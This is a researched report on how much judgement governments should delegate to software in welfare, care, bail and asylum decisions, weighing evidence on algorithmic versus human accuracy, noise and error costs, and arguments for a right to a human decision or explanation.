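# How much judgement to delegate to AI systems in welfare and human rights decisions

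## What it means to delegate a decision

Delegating a decision means letting software make all or part of a decision that a person would otherwise make. Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets care at home and whom to investigate for fraud. Some of it does calculations that clerks once did by hand, some estimates how likely a person is to lose their home or reoffend, and the newest kind writes notes and letters. In this report, the caseworker is the official or contracted professional who handles the individual case, and the affected person is the person whose benefit, care, liberty or family life depends on the outcome.

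Delegation is seldom all or nothing, because a decision has several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work people do with automated machines into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. Their scheme applies to any machine with an operator, but a public decision has further requirements, since an authority that refuses to help someone normally owes that person reasons and a chance to object.

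### One application, six stages

Mrs Hall, an invented example, is 81 and lives alone. After two falls, she asks her local authority for help with washing, dressing and meals under a scheme that pays for "reasonable and necessary" care for people over 67. Reaching a final answer to her request involves six tasks.

1. Collecting the facts: her age and income, what she can still do for herself, who helps her now. Software can fetch the first two from government records, and it can record a home visit and write it up.
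2. Interpreting the rule. If her daughter visits on Sundays, is paid help on Sundays still "necessary"? A department can fix the answer for everyone in advance and put it into code, or a caseworker can ask a language model what the guidance means.
3. Assessing her need. A scoring formula can turn her answers into a level of need.
4. Deciding: ten hours a week, or six, or none. Software can propose the figure or simply issue it.
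5. Giving reasons. A language model can draft the letter, even where a person made the decision that the letter explains.
6. Hearing her challenge when she replies that six hours are too few. Software can sort her letter, check the sums or run the whole assessment again.

The authority can hand over any one of these and keep the rest. It might let software write up the home visit and leave everything else to a social worker. Or it might send the social worker to collect the facts and let a formula set the hours. Officials could call both arrangements "AI-assisted", though in the second the social worker has no say in how many hours Mrs Hall gets.

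*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the first stage separately, using care assessments in England. Each of 1,102 carers was given one of three versions of a story about Alex, a man or woman with a chronic illness who meets a social worker for an assessment. In the first version, the social worker types notes. In the second, software records and summarises the meeting, and the social worker corrects the summary. In the third, nobody checks the software's summary. The social worker makes the decision in all three, so only the note-taking differs.

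The carers then judged the fairness of the process. With typed notes, carers who agreed that the process gave the social worker enough information for a fair decision outnumbered those who disagreed by 39 percentage points. The margin was 43 points with checked machine notes, but with unchecked notes, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 14 points. Checked machine notes still did worse than typed notes on respect for Alex's privacy, scoring 15 against 53. The carers were giving opinions about a story, and Meers and colleagues do not claim that their online panel is representative. These opinions also cannot establish which notes were more accurate.

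Separate, less reassuring evidence on accuracy comes from the London School of Economics, where researchers had language models summarise care case notes. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men, while similar needs in women were more often left out or softened. The researchers could not tell which models councils use, so the result is a warning, not a measurement of any council's files. Summarising notes looks clerical, but it can settle much of the assessment. If the summary of Mrs Hall's visit omits that she is unable to climb into the bath, the person who later sets her hours has less reason to grant help with washing.

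### Three kinds of software

The word "algorithm" covers systems that work in very different ways. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, which draws on research in eight European countries, describes a range from fixed decision trees to risk scoring and large language models.

A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written and does not learn from data. Dutch child benefit is an example, at least as *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) described it. When a birth is registered, the child receives an identifying number, which the system uses to gather official data and prepare a claim. The parents confirm the details, and the software works out whether they qualify. It repeats the process when the child reaches an age that changes the payment.

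Developers fit a predictive model to records of what happened to people in the past, and the model then gives a new person a score or a category. Los Angeles County uses one to find people at risk of homelessness so that it can offer help early. In the preprint *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) reports that preliminary assessments found a substantial reduction in homelessness. A score may predict well what will happen to a person, but it is an estimate based on people with similar records, not a finding of fact about that person.

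Language models read and write text. Their most visible use in English social care is note-taking, as in the Alex experiment, where a tool turns a recorded conversation into a completed template. Meers and colleagues count over 40 local authorities that have piloted one such product, Magic Notes. One of them, Sandwell, estimated that it cut administrative time by 63 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the charity CARE, reports that 85 authorities use AI transcription in social care, a figure it attributes to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It also mentions erroneous warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. According to CASCAIDr (2026), the Institute's study was based on interviews with 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities, so it can show that such errors occur but not how often.

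Simple rules are not necessarily the safest of the three. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against people who had claimed benefits, used no machine learning. As Considine and colleagues describe it, the system matched benefit records against tax returns, averaged each person's annual earnings and sent out debt notices with no human oversight. The averaging was a basic error, because someone who earned nothing for six months and a full wage for the next six would appear to have had a steady income throughout, and so to have claimed benefits wrongly.

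### Arrangements of person and machine

Whatever the software, an authority has to choose what happens to its output. The system may decide alone, as with the Dutch child benefit. It may recommend. In the Flemish employment service, by the account of Considine and colleagues, a model estimated each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and suggested either job-matching or training, and the adviser could accept the suggestion or override it. (An override is a departure from the system's output before the decision goes out. An appeal comes afterwards, and from the affected person.)

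The system may also select cases. A fraud model that picks 500 files for inspection determines who has to produce bank statements, though it doesn't decide anyone's entitlement. Finally, the system may settle routine cases and pass the exceptions to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a welfare eligibility system that should alert a person, and hand over control where necessary, when income records conflict with what the applicant declared or when there is hardship that no document shows.

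That last arrangement may combine the advantages of software and human judgement, but it depends on the software detecting that a case is unusual. EDPS points out that systems often cannot assess their own limits reliably, and that they will not hand a case over unless somebody builds a mechanism for it. If the form has no box for Mrs Hall's failing memory, the software will treat her case as routine.

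Engineers and regulators use phrases about a "loop" to describe the person's position. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person acts, so Mrs Hall's letter can't go out until a caseworker approves her six hours. With a human on the loop, the letters go out automatically while somebody monitors them and can step in. The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) uses it as another name for "on the loop" in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). In *Principles into Practice*, a teaching resource on military ethics, it means strategic oversight without detailed control. The second meaning is more useful for public administration because it describes the senior official who never sees Mrs Hall's file but can change the formula or switch the system off.

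Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, in the revised wording on PetroWiki, has one level at which the computer acts if the human approves and a next level at which it acts unless the human disapproves. Both designs may have the same caseworker at the same screen, but if she has no time to review a case, the applicant is left waiting under the first and receives a decision that nobody has read under the second.

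The labels also don't indicate how much the person contributes. Police in Durham, in the north of England, used a predictive model called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but in practice they frequently followed the score, according to EDPS. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* explains that, under European data protection law, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies machine-made profiles without any real influence on the result.

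### Fixed rules and judgement

Mrs Hall's scheme involves two different kinds of decision. The first is whether she is over 67, and any two competent clerks will agree on that from her date of birth. The second is whether ten hours of care is reasonable and necessary. Two competent social workers might look at the same kitchen and stairs and reach different figures without either having made a mistake.

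The second question calls for judgement. Part of it is prediction, and a model may well be good at estimating how likely she is to fall again if nobody helps her dress. But applying the rule also means deciding how much risk she should have to live with, whether the authority may count on her daughter, and how much weight to give her wish to wash in the morning rather than at four in the afternoon. More data on falls will not settle these questions. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), by the French data protection authority CNIL, similarly says that some decisions depend on ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods.

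Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves its user to choose between lawful outcomes in light of the case. If both eight and ten hours would be lawful for Mrs Hall, the choice between them is discretion, and the weighing that leads to it is judgement. Once a department puts a single answer into code, that discretion passes to whoever wrote the code. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, quoted by Considine and colleagues, held that front-line public work needs "judgement that cannot be programmed". His claim is open to debate, as they note. Software can produce a number of hours, but it is harder to say whether that number answers the legal question.

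Discretion also lets in the assumptions and biases of individual workers, as Considine and colleagues note, so what a claimant gets can depend on which adviser she meets. If a rule is vague enough for one caseworker to fit it to Mrs Hall's life, another can use it to treat her worse than her neighbour. Even fixed rules sometimes require judgement. If her passport and her pension record give different birth dates, for example, someone has to decide which to believe.

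Both methods can wrongly refuse a person something she has a right to, or wrongly grant her something she has no right to. An authority can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, for instance by asking for more proof, so the balance between them is a policy choice. The errors also affect different people. A wrongful refusal harms Mrs Hall's health, while a wrongful grant costs public money. Dedyaev judges whether a welfare system works mainly as support or mainly as control by asking who loses when it flags someone by mistake. In the Los Angeles scheme, a false alarm means that the county spends money on a person who would have kept her home anyway, whereas in a fraud-detection scheme it can mean an accusation against an honest claimant.

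### What sets welfare and rights decisions apart

Much of the general advice on human oversight is written for businesses that automate decisions about people. PDPC recommends setting the level of human involvement by the probability and severity of harm. Its example is an online shop that suggests food to its customers. The shop needs no human in the loop because customers decide for themselves whether to buy.

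Mrs Hall cannot decline the suggestion and go elsewhere. For many applicants the state is the only provider they can afford, so a refusal is final unless they can get it changed. Many are also in urgent need. An authority can pay missed benefit later, but nobody can go back and provide missed care. Other decisions are coercive, such as those about holding a suspect in custody, removing a child from a parent or collecting a debt. Automation can add to the coercion, as it did in Robodebt. Considine and colleagues describe how people who disputed a debt had to produce evidence that their old earnings declarations were correct, although the agency had not shown them to be wrong.

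Different stages of these decisions also affect different rights. Collecting facts and recording a conversation in someone's bedroom can intrude on privacy. Interpreting the rule and setting the award affect the right to social security. Unequal treatment can occur at any stage, including in a summary that plays down a woman's needs. The right to a fair hearing depends above all on how the authority explains its decision and handles a challenge, since Mrs Hall can hardly contest a figure if nobody can tell her where it came from. In the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *When algorithms decide on social welfare* (2025), the researcher Doris Allhutter argues that authorities should make clear on what basis they assess people before they adopt the latest technology.

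Delegating a decision therefore means deciding which stages a person should keep and what power that person must have over the result. The stages to keep may be different for child benefit than for home care or custody. But keeping a person at a stage achieves little if that person can do nothing there. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm based on schools' past results. It set up an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Langer (2026), reporting on a research seminar, says that an effective overseer needs access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change what happens, self-control and fitting intentions. Mrs Hall's caseworker would need, at the least, to see how the software arrived at six hours, to have time to compare that figure with what she saw in the house, and to be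 allowed to record a different one.

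## Where machines judge better, and what that shows

Letting Mrs Hall's caseworker change the six hours is useful only if the caseworker's figure is usually better. Researchers have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the experts have seldom done better. That record is the strongest argument for delegating more judgement to AI systems.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Burgess. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as the crime, the sentence, age and earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable to success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists who could see the same facts were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction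 for every offender. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison of this kind.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist, reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In the clinical method, a person weighs the facts in their head. In the statistical or "mechanical" method, a fixed procedure combines them, so the same facts always give the same prediction. A clerk could have done Burgess's count with a pencil. According to Grove and Meehl, who corrected how one study was scored, the formula did at least as well as the expert in every comparison.

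Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled the research on health and human behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average than expert judgement. Grove and Meehl report that the comparison covered 136 studies, on matters from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violations and business bankruptcy, and that the expert always had at least the same information as the formula. The formula clearly won in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the expert clearly won in 8. A clear win meant a gap such as 60 per cent of predictions right against 50 per cent. The 8 studies the expert won had no field or profession in common, and training and experience made little or no difference.

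One of the older studies suggests that the experts went wrong in how they combined their observations. In 1941 Wittman compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. From the figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale was right for about 81 per cent of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45 per cent. Yet some of the items were themselves a psychiatrist's impressions of the patient, so the scale still depended on clinical observation.

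That supports one of the arrangements open to Mrs Hall's authority, in which a social worker visits the house and a formula sets the hours. But in all these studies a later outcome settled who was right, such as whether the patient recovered or the parolee reoffended. No later outcome will settle whether ten hours of care was "reasonable and necessary".

### The New York bail study

The best-known modern comparison looks at how American judges decide, soon after an arrest, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, chose this decision because the law makes it depend on a prediction. In New York, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court.

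In their 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues started from the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They fitted a predictive model to part of the data, using each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, and tested it on cases not used in the fitting. Judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to return to court, compared with 15.2 per cent of all released defendants.

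The judges might have taken that risk knowingly, because they set a high bar for jailing anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned more or less at random. If judges rank risk well, a stricter judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, and then the next riskiest people. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth, and could have drawn all the extra people from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants. Only a third of them came from that group.

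Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court that released people in order of predicted risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that such a court could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime. Crime here means mainly failure to appear in court. Racial disparities would also have fallen. The real judges already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the model outperformed judges who had some statistical help.

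This is strong evidence about one model, but other machines have done worse. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American courts, was no more accurate than lay people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the study's design inflated the lay people's accuracy, because they learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and judges don't get that feedback. They also cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of predictive power, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.

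The Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on nine facts about a defendant, also failed to outperform judges in a randomised trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports that giving judges the score's recommendations did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judges with the score would have made those decisions worse. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the score raised more false alarms than the judges did and would have imposed cash bail too harshly.

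### Language models as decision-makers

The same trial could be used to test a language model, because Ben-Michael's statistical method can estimate how any other way of deciding would have performed on the same cases. Replacing the judge with the language model also gave worse results. The paper first appeared in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since, so this result does not establish the limit of what they can do.

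Exam results are weak evidence that machines judge better than people. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that a version of ChatGPT released in March 2023 passed the American bar exam at the 90th percentile. But the facts in an exam question are already sorted, and the examiners have agreed on what counts as a good answer.

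Eligibility decisions are harder to test than bail decisions, which can be checked against whether the defendant came back to court. For benefit claims, somebody must first establish the right answer for a large set of real files, for instance by asking several experienced caseworkers to decide each file independently. Their answer can serve as the standard when they agree, but the files they disagree on have no single right answer for the model to match, and those may be the cases that matter most. An authority that wants a language model to decide on home care would need to run a test like this on its own files, with the model it intends to use.

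### Noise

The New York judges had information that the model lacked, such as a defendant's manner and clothes, but it seems not to have helped them. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. When they simulated releasing defendants in order of how likely this model thought the judges were to release them, the results were much better than those of the real judges. The model had learned the judges' general habits and left out whatever varied with mood or with some striking feature of the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

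Noise is variation between decisions on similar cases, while bias pushes decisions in one direction. A court can be unbiased on average and still be very noisy if half its judges are too harsh and the other half too lenient.

In the United States, asylum grant rates can differ widely between judges in the same court. TRAC, a nonprofit project that compiles court data, compared six years of judges' decisions in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 97.1 per cent of cases and another in 4.8 per cent. In New York City, the highest and lowest rates were 92.4 and 2.6 per cent.

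Differences of this size put a lower limit on the judges' error rate, even if we don't know which decisions were right. Suppose the two San Francisco judges had heard the same cases. Their grant rates differ by about 92 percentage points, so at least 92 of every 100 applicants would win before one judge and lose before the other. If each case has one right answer, one judge is wrong every time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 46 per cent.

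However, the judges did not hear the same cases. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) lists other things that affect a judge's rate, including the applicants' nationality, whether they have a lawyer and whether they are in detention. Some of the gap is therefore not noise. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research that found extreme variation among judges even where courts assigned cases at random, so caseloads can't explain all of it. The calculation would not work for Mrs Hall's hours, where two different figures may both be lawful.

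Software can remove this variation completely, since the same inputs give the same result, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. TRAC reports that immigration judges denied 94 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026, three-quarters had become more likely to deny them, by 33 percentage points on average. If every judge denied 94 per cent of cases, the gaps between their rates would disappear, but that would not show that each refusal was right. A machine trained on decisions from 2021 would be just as consistent as one trained on decisions from 2026, and it would let far more people stay.

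### Speed, and people who never apply

Machines are also quick. Coglianese points out that some people now wait years for a decision from an administrative tribunal or agency. For someone who can't wash or dress without help, a roughly right decision this week may help more than a careful one months later.

Comparisons of caseworkers with machines usually leave out people who were entitled to help but never applied because they didn't know about the scheme, couldn't manage the form or felt ashamed. An office that waits for applications never refuses these people, so its error rate doesn't include them, even though they go without help. The Dutch child benefit system reaches many such families because it starts from the registration of a birth. Caseworkers could in principle search the registers too, but few offices could spare the staff.

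This advantage depends on the facts already being in a register. A department could find everyone over 67 and write to them, or pay them a flat sum automatically. It could not award Mrs Hall ten hours of care this way, because no register records that she has trouble getting into the bath. Automatic awards therefore suit benefits with simple conditions, and for those a rule-based system is enough. They are a good reason to delegate, but they have little to do with machines judging better.

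### Missing outcomes and poor substitutes

Even when a machine beats people in a test, the test may be a poor one. Researchers usually have to compare machines with people using records of the people's own decisions. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this "selective labels" problem the core difficulty in evaluating a replacement for a human decision. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, and their results held under some fairly extreme assumptions about how the jailed defendants might differ. They also note that the older studies of experts and formulas largely ignored the problem, which makes it hard to know how far to trust those studies.

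In welfare the missing outcomes could hide the most serious errors. Suppose the authority wrongly refuses to help Mrs Hall and she is too tired to appeal. Her file then looks exactly like one recording a correct refusal. A model trained on thousands of such files will learn to refuse people like her, and it will appear accurate when tested on other files from the same office.

The machine may also be predicting the wrong thing. The University of Exeter's *Algorithms 22% more accurate at predicting welfare dependency* (2021) describes a study in which Dario Sansone and Anna Zhu followed a sample of people in the Australian benefit system for three years. Their models were 22 per cent more accurate than the best standard profiling method at predicting how much of that time people would spend on income support. The study compared the models with other formulas, not with caseworkers. Such forecasts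 may help an agency decide whom to offer early support, as Sansone and Zhu propose, with the forecasts complementing caseworkers' expertise. But they do not show who should receive a benefit. A woman with a permanent disability may be almost certain to need payments for the next three years, and she may be entitled to all of them.

*Judging facts, judging norms* also distinguishes predicting a fact from judging what should follow from it, and gives bail and sentencing as examples of courts using the prediction to settle the judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that prediction is limited in this way. They chose bail because the legal question was so narrow, and they warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where punishment, deterrence and remorse matter as well as the risk of another offence. Deciding Mrs Hall's hours is closer to sentencing than to bail, because it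 too depends on more than a prediction.

### When the more accurate machine does more harm

Even if the records are complete and the machine is designed to predict the right outcome, counting its errors can mislead, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose that, out of 10,000 applications for home care, caseworkers wrongly refuse 600 and wrongly grant 600, while a machine wrongly refuses 700 and wrongly grants 100. The machine makes 800 errors and the caseworkers 1,200, so the machine is right 92 per cent of the time and the caseworkers 88 per cent, but the machine wrongly refuses 100 more applications.

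If one wrongful refusal does *w* times as much harm as one wrongful grant, the caseworkers' total harm is 600*w* + 600 and the machine's is 700*w* + 100. The machine does more harm when *w* is greater than 5.

| Harm of a wrongful refusal, relative to a wrongful grant | Caseworkers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 6,600 | 7,100 |

A weight of 5 means that the authority considers turning away one person who qualifies as bad as paying for five who don't. That might be too high for a small grant towards a new cooker, but many people would set the weight much higher for help with washing and eating. The weight is a policy choice and can't be worked out from data on past applications.

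The authority in the example may not have to reject the machine, because it may be able to change which errors the machine makes. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that many predictive models calculate a score and compare it with a cut-off. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a more generous cut-off gave 550 wrongful refusals and 450 wrongful grants. The machine would then make 1,000 errors, 200 more than before, but it would do less harm than the caseworkers whatever relative weight the authority gave the two kinds of error. The authority should therefore choose that weight and set the cut-off to match before comparing the machine with the caseworkers. If a rule-based system has no cut-off, somebody has to rewrite its conditions instead.

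The totals also don't show how the errors are spread. Seven hundred wrongful refusals could fall on 700 people with nothing in common, or on every applicant whose main difficulty is a failing memory. Suppose 100 caseworkers handle 100 applications each, and one of them believes that a daughter's Sunday visits rule out paid help for the whole week. That caseworker's mistake can affect at most 100 applicants. If a programmer puts the same mistake into the code, it can affect all 10,000, as Robodebt's averaging affected people across the country. Reapplying won't help, because the software will give the same answer to the same facts.

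Shared errors do have the advantage of leaving a pattern. An auditor who notices that applicants with visiting daughters never get help can trace the cause, and one correction will fix every later decision. It is harder to find the one caseworker in a hundred who makes the same mistake, and harder still to be sure she has changed her mind. How much the pattern helps depends on how soon somebody checks, since a fast system can send thousands of wrong letters in the meantime.

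### A right to a better decision

Coglianese argues that people should have a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He builds on the work of the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who found no general justification for a right to a human decision. Both argue that the critics' objections to algorithms, that they are opaque and biased, also apply to judges and caseworkers, who have biases too and whose reasons can be very hard to find out. Engineers can in principle correct a biased model mathematically, whereas human prejudice can be very hard to root out. If a tool is flawed, improving it may be more sensible than handing the decision back to people, which could bring back worse mistakes.

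Coglianese would require agencies to design their systems carefully, validate them and audit them repeatedly. He accepts that people may still do better with one-off situations and fundamental choices of value. He also thinks the public may eventually demand a right to have a machine decide some matters. The results of Kleinberg and colleagues make that demand understandable for bail in New York. A defendant who was likely to return to court, but went to jail because he drew a strict judge on a bad day, has a legitimate complaint against human judgement.

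The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi reply that human failings do not by themselves justify machines. The asylum figures illustrate their point. A court whose judges differ by 90 percentage points needs to change, but it could do so without software, by assigning two judges to each case, showing all its judges how their rates compare, or writing clearer guidance. Software that outperforms the court now may not outperform it after those changes. An authority should compare the machine with the best human process it could afford, and count the audits that Coglianese requires as part of the machine's cost.

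Authorities can delegate some decisions to a model and leave the rest to people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a reanalysis of the New York bail data by Rambachan (2024), which made weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using a model's decisions only where judges made such mistakes improved on human judgement alone. When the model replaced every decision, the result depended on how one weighed jailing people unnecessarily against releasing people who then broke the rules.

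## Reasons to want a human decision even from an accurate machine

Suppose tests show that the authority's software sets care hours with fewer harmful errors than its social workers, and find no group of applicants it treats worse. Mrs Hall might still object to a machine deciding how often somebody helps her wash. Philosophers and lawyers have given several reasons why she might be right, though most of them could be met by something less than a human decision.

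In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain things, such as the work of judges and psychotherapists, even if they can be made to do them. He thought that however clever a computer became, its intelligence would remain alien to human concerns. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was troubled that people confided in it.

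Weizenbaum grants that the machine may succeed, so no test result can refute his claim. He has to defend it on grounds other than performance.

### Three rights with one name

Many governments now endorse a "right to a human decision", but they mean different things by it. *The right to human decision*, a paper on these proposals, distinguishes three forms. In the first, a machine decides, and the affected person can appeal to a human reviewer who has the final word. The second lets people opt out and have a human decide from the start. The third, which Weizenbaum wanted, excludes machines from a whole class of decisions, whatever the people affected prefer.

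The paper adds that the line between a human and an AI decision is not always clear. Aziz Huq, on whose work Coglianese builds, similarly argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people choose the data and the target for every predictive model, so a right to "some human involvement" would already be satisfied everywhere. He concludes that the right is meaningful only if a person exercises judgement after the machine has classified somebody.

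A social worker might decide Mrs Hall's hours, listen to what she has to say about them, explain them to her, or be available to answer the phone when something goes wrong. A reason for a person to do one of these jobs isn't necessarily a reason for a person to do the others.

### Accuracy across all cases

Huq tests four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasons and treat people as individuals, and the effects on everyone else.

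His main example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing help after an automated background check. Rubel, Castro and Pham report in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* that the check attributed to her the criminal charges of another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois, and those of a Chantel Taylor in Florida. The software matched database records and made no prediction. The mistake was discovered only because one person took the trouble to look.

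Her case seems to show that people make decisions more accurate, but a formula often keeps the overall risk of error lower than an expert does, as the parole and bail studies found. Huq points out that American courts ask whether a procedure keeps that risk acceptably low, and don't promise each person a correct answer. Letting people change the formula's output may also make it less accurate, as probation officers' overrides did in studies Huq cites.

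Huq also cites federal sentencing, where judges once had to follow a set of guidelines that he calls a very elementary algorithm. After the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them, starting in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. This is weaker evidence than the probation studies, because two judges can differ without either being wrong. Huq notes that we can't say which differences are unwarranted without a view of why we punish.

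Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore a machine's advice when it would help them most, and that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the machine. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most strongly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well there.

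Accuracy therefore gives no general reason to prefer people. It is a reason to prefer a person who can find out something the software can't, but engineers can sometimes remove that advantage. Rubel and colleagues report that ChoicePoint, another company that confused the two Catherine Taylors, already held the address and Social Security number that would have told them apart, but its instant report didn't use them.

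### A chance to be heard

Mrs Hall may want to speak to someone even if it changes nothing. *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, a study of human oversight in European law, describes how law relies on a human encounter to make people feel heard. Huq doubts that the wish to be heard by a person can support a right to a human decision. He suggests that the need for a human listener may be a matter of habit, and that treatment we find insensitive may seem ordinary to our children.

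ELIZA is some evidence for his doubt. People confided in a program that mostly rearranged their words, so a modern language model can probably make many people feel heard. But Mrs Hall could feel heard and still get six hours. She has a stronger claim to a hearing that can change the result, because she knows things about her life that are not in the file.

Huq has three replies to this stronger claim. The first is that appeals also attract people who were correctly refused, and some of them may win. For each Catherine Taylor there may be one such winner, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylor. The reviewer can't easily tell the two apart, and wealth or social class may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case.

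How much this matters depends again on how the authority weighs each kind of error. If appeals overturn 100 wrongful refusals and 300 correct ones, they do more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than three times as bad as a wrongful grant. Huq's point about who appeals is harder to answer, because someone as tired as Mrs Hall may never appeal. An authority could reduce that problem by telephoning everyone it refuses.

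His second reply is that extra facts are useless when the law has already listed the facts that count. That is true when the question is whether Mrs Hall is over 67, but much less so when it is whether her care is "reasonable and necessary", where it could matter that she has stopped bathing because she is afraid of falling. Huq thinks that even open standards tend to harden into rules once officials have applied them to thousands of cases. Some do, but that makes it more important for an unusual applicant to be able to explain why the usual rule doesn't fit.

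Finally, Huq says that if the software is missing something important, engineers should correct it for everyone. Reviewing individual cases uses money that could pay for that work, and may delay it, though he accepts that reviews can help reveal faults in the system. But Mrs Hall needs help washing this winter, and a formula improved next year would come too late for that.

Her argument requires a listener who can look beyond the file and whose findings can change the award, but that listener need not be human. A language model could take her account at any hour, ask a sensible question about the bath and add the answer to her assessment. The authority could test whether such answers changed awards when they should. A reply that only thanked her for her comments and repeated the figure would not give her a hearing, whether a model or a caseworker wrote it.

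### The right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people dealing with a powerful institution need to be able to influence its rules, plan their lives around them, and challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh calls looking after one's own interests in this way "informed self-advocacy". It matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, where officials have much more power and knowledge than the people they deal with.

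This supports a right only if three conditions hold. The interest must be important, widely shared and under threat; explanations must protect it better than the alternatives would; and providing them must not impose a burden that anyone could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh defends the second condition with the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected for several low-skill jobs that used personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what the score meant, so they would have needed the reasons for using the test as well as the result.

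Vredenburgh asks that the explanation give the relevant rule, the main reasons for it and, where people need to plan, what generally leads to the outcome they want. It doesn't have to trace every step of the calculation. Mrs Hall might learn that the formula deducts two hours when a relative visits every week, because the authority expects relatives to help. She could then reply that her daughter comes to talk and has a bad back. In Robodebt, once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing exactly how the agency had produced their own notices.

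Huq finds demands for reasons less persuasive. He observes that governments do many things without giving reasons, and that the reasons behind an algorithm already exist in its designers' choices. But Mrs Hall could know why the designers chose to deduct two hours from everyone with a visiting relative and still not know that this deduction had been applied to her.

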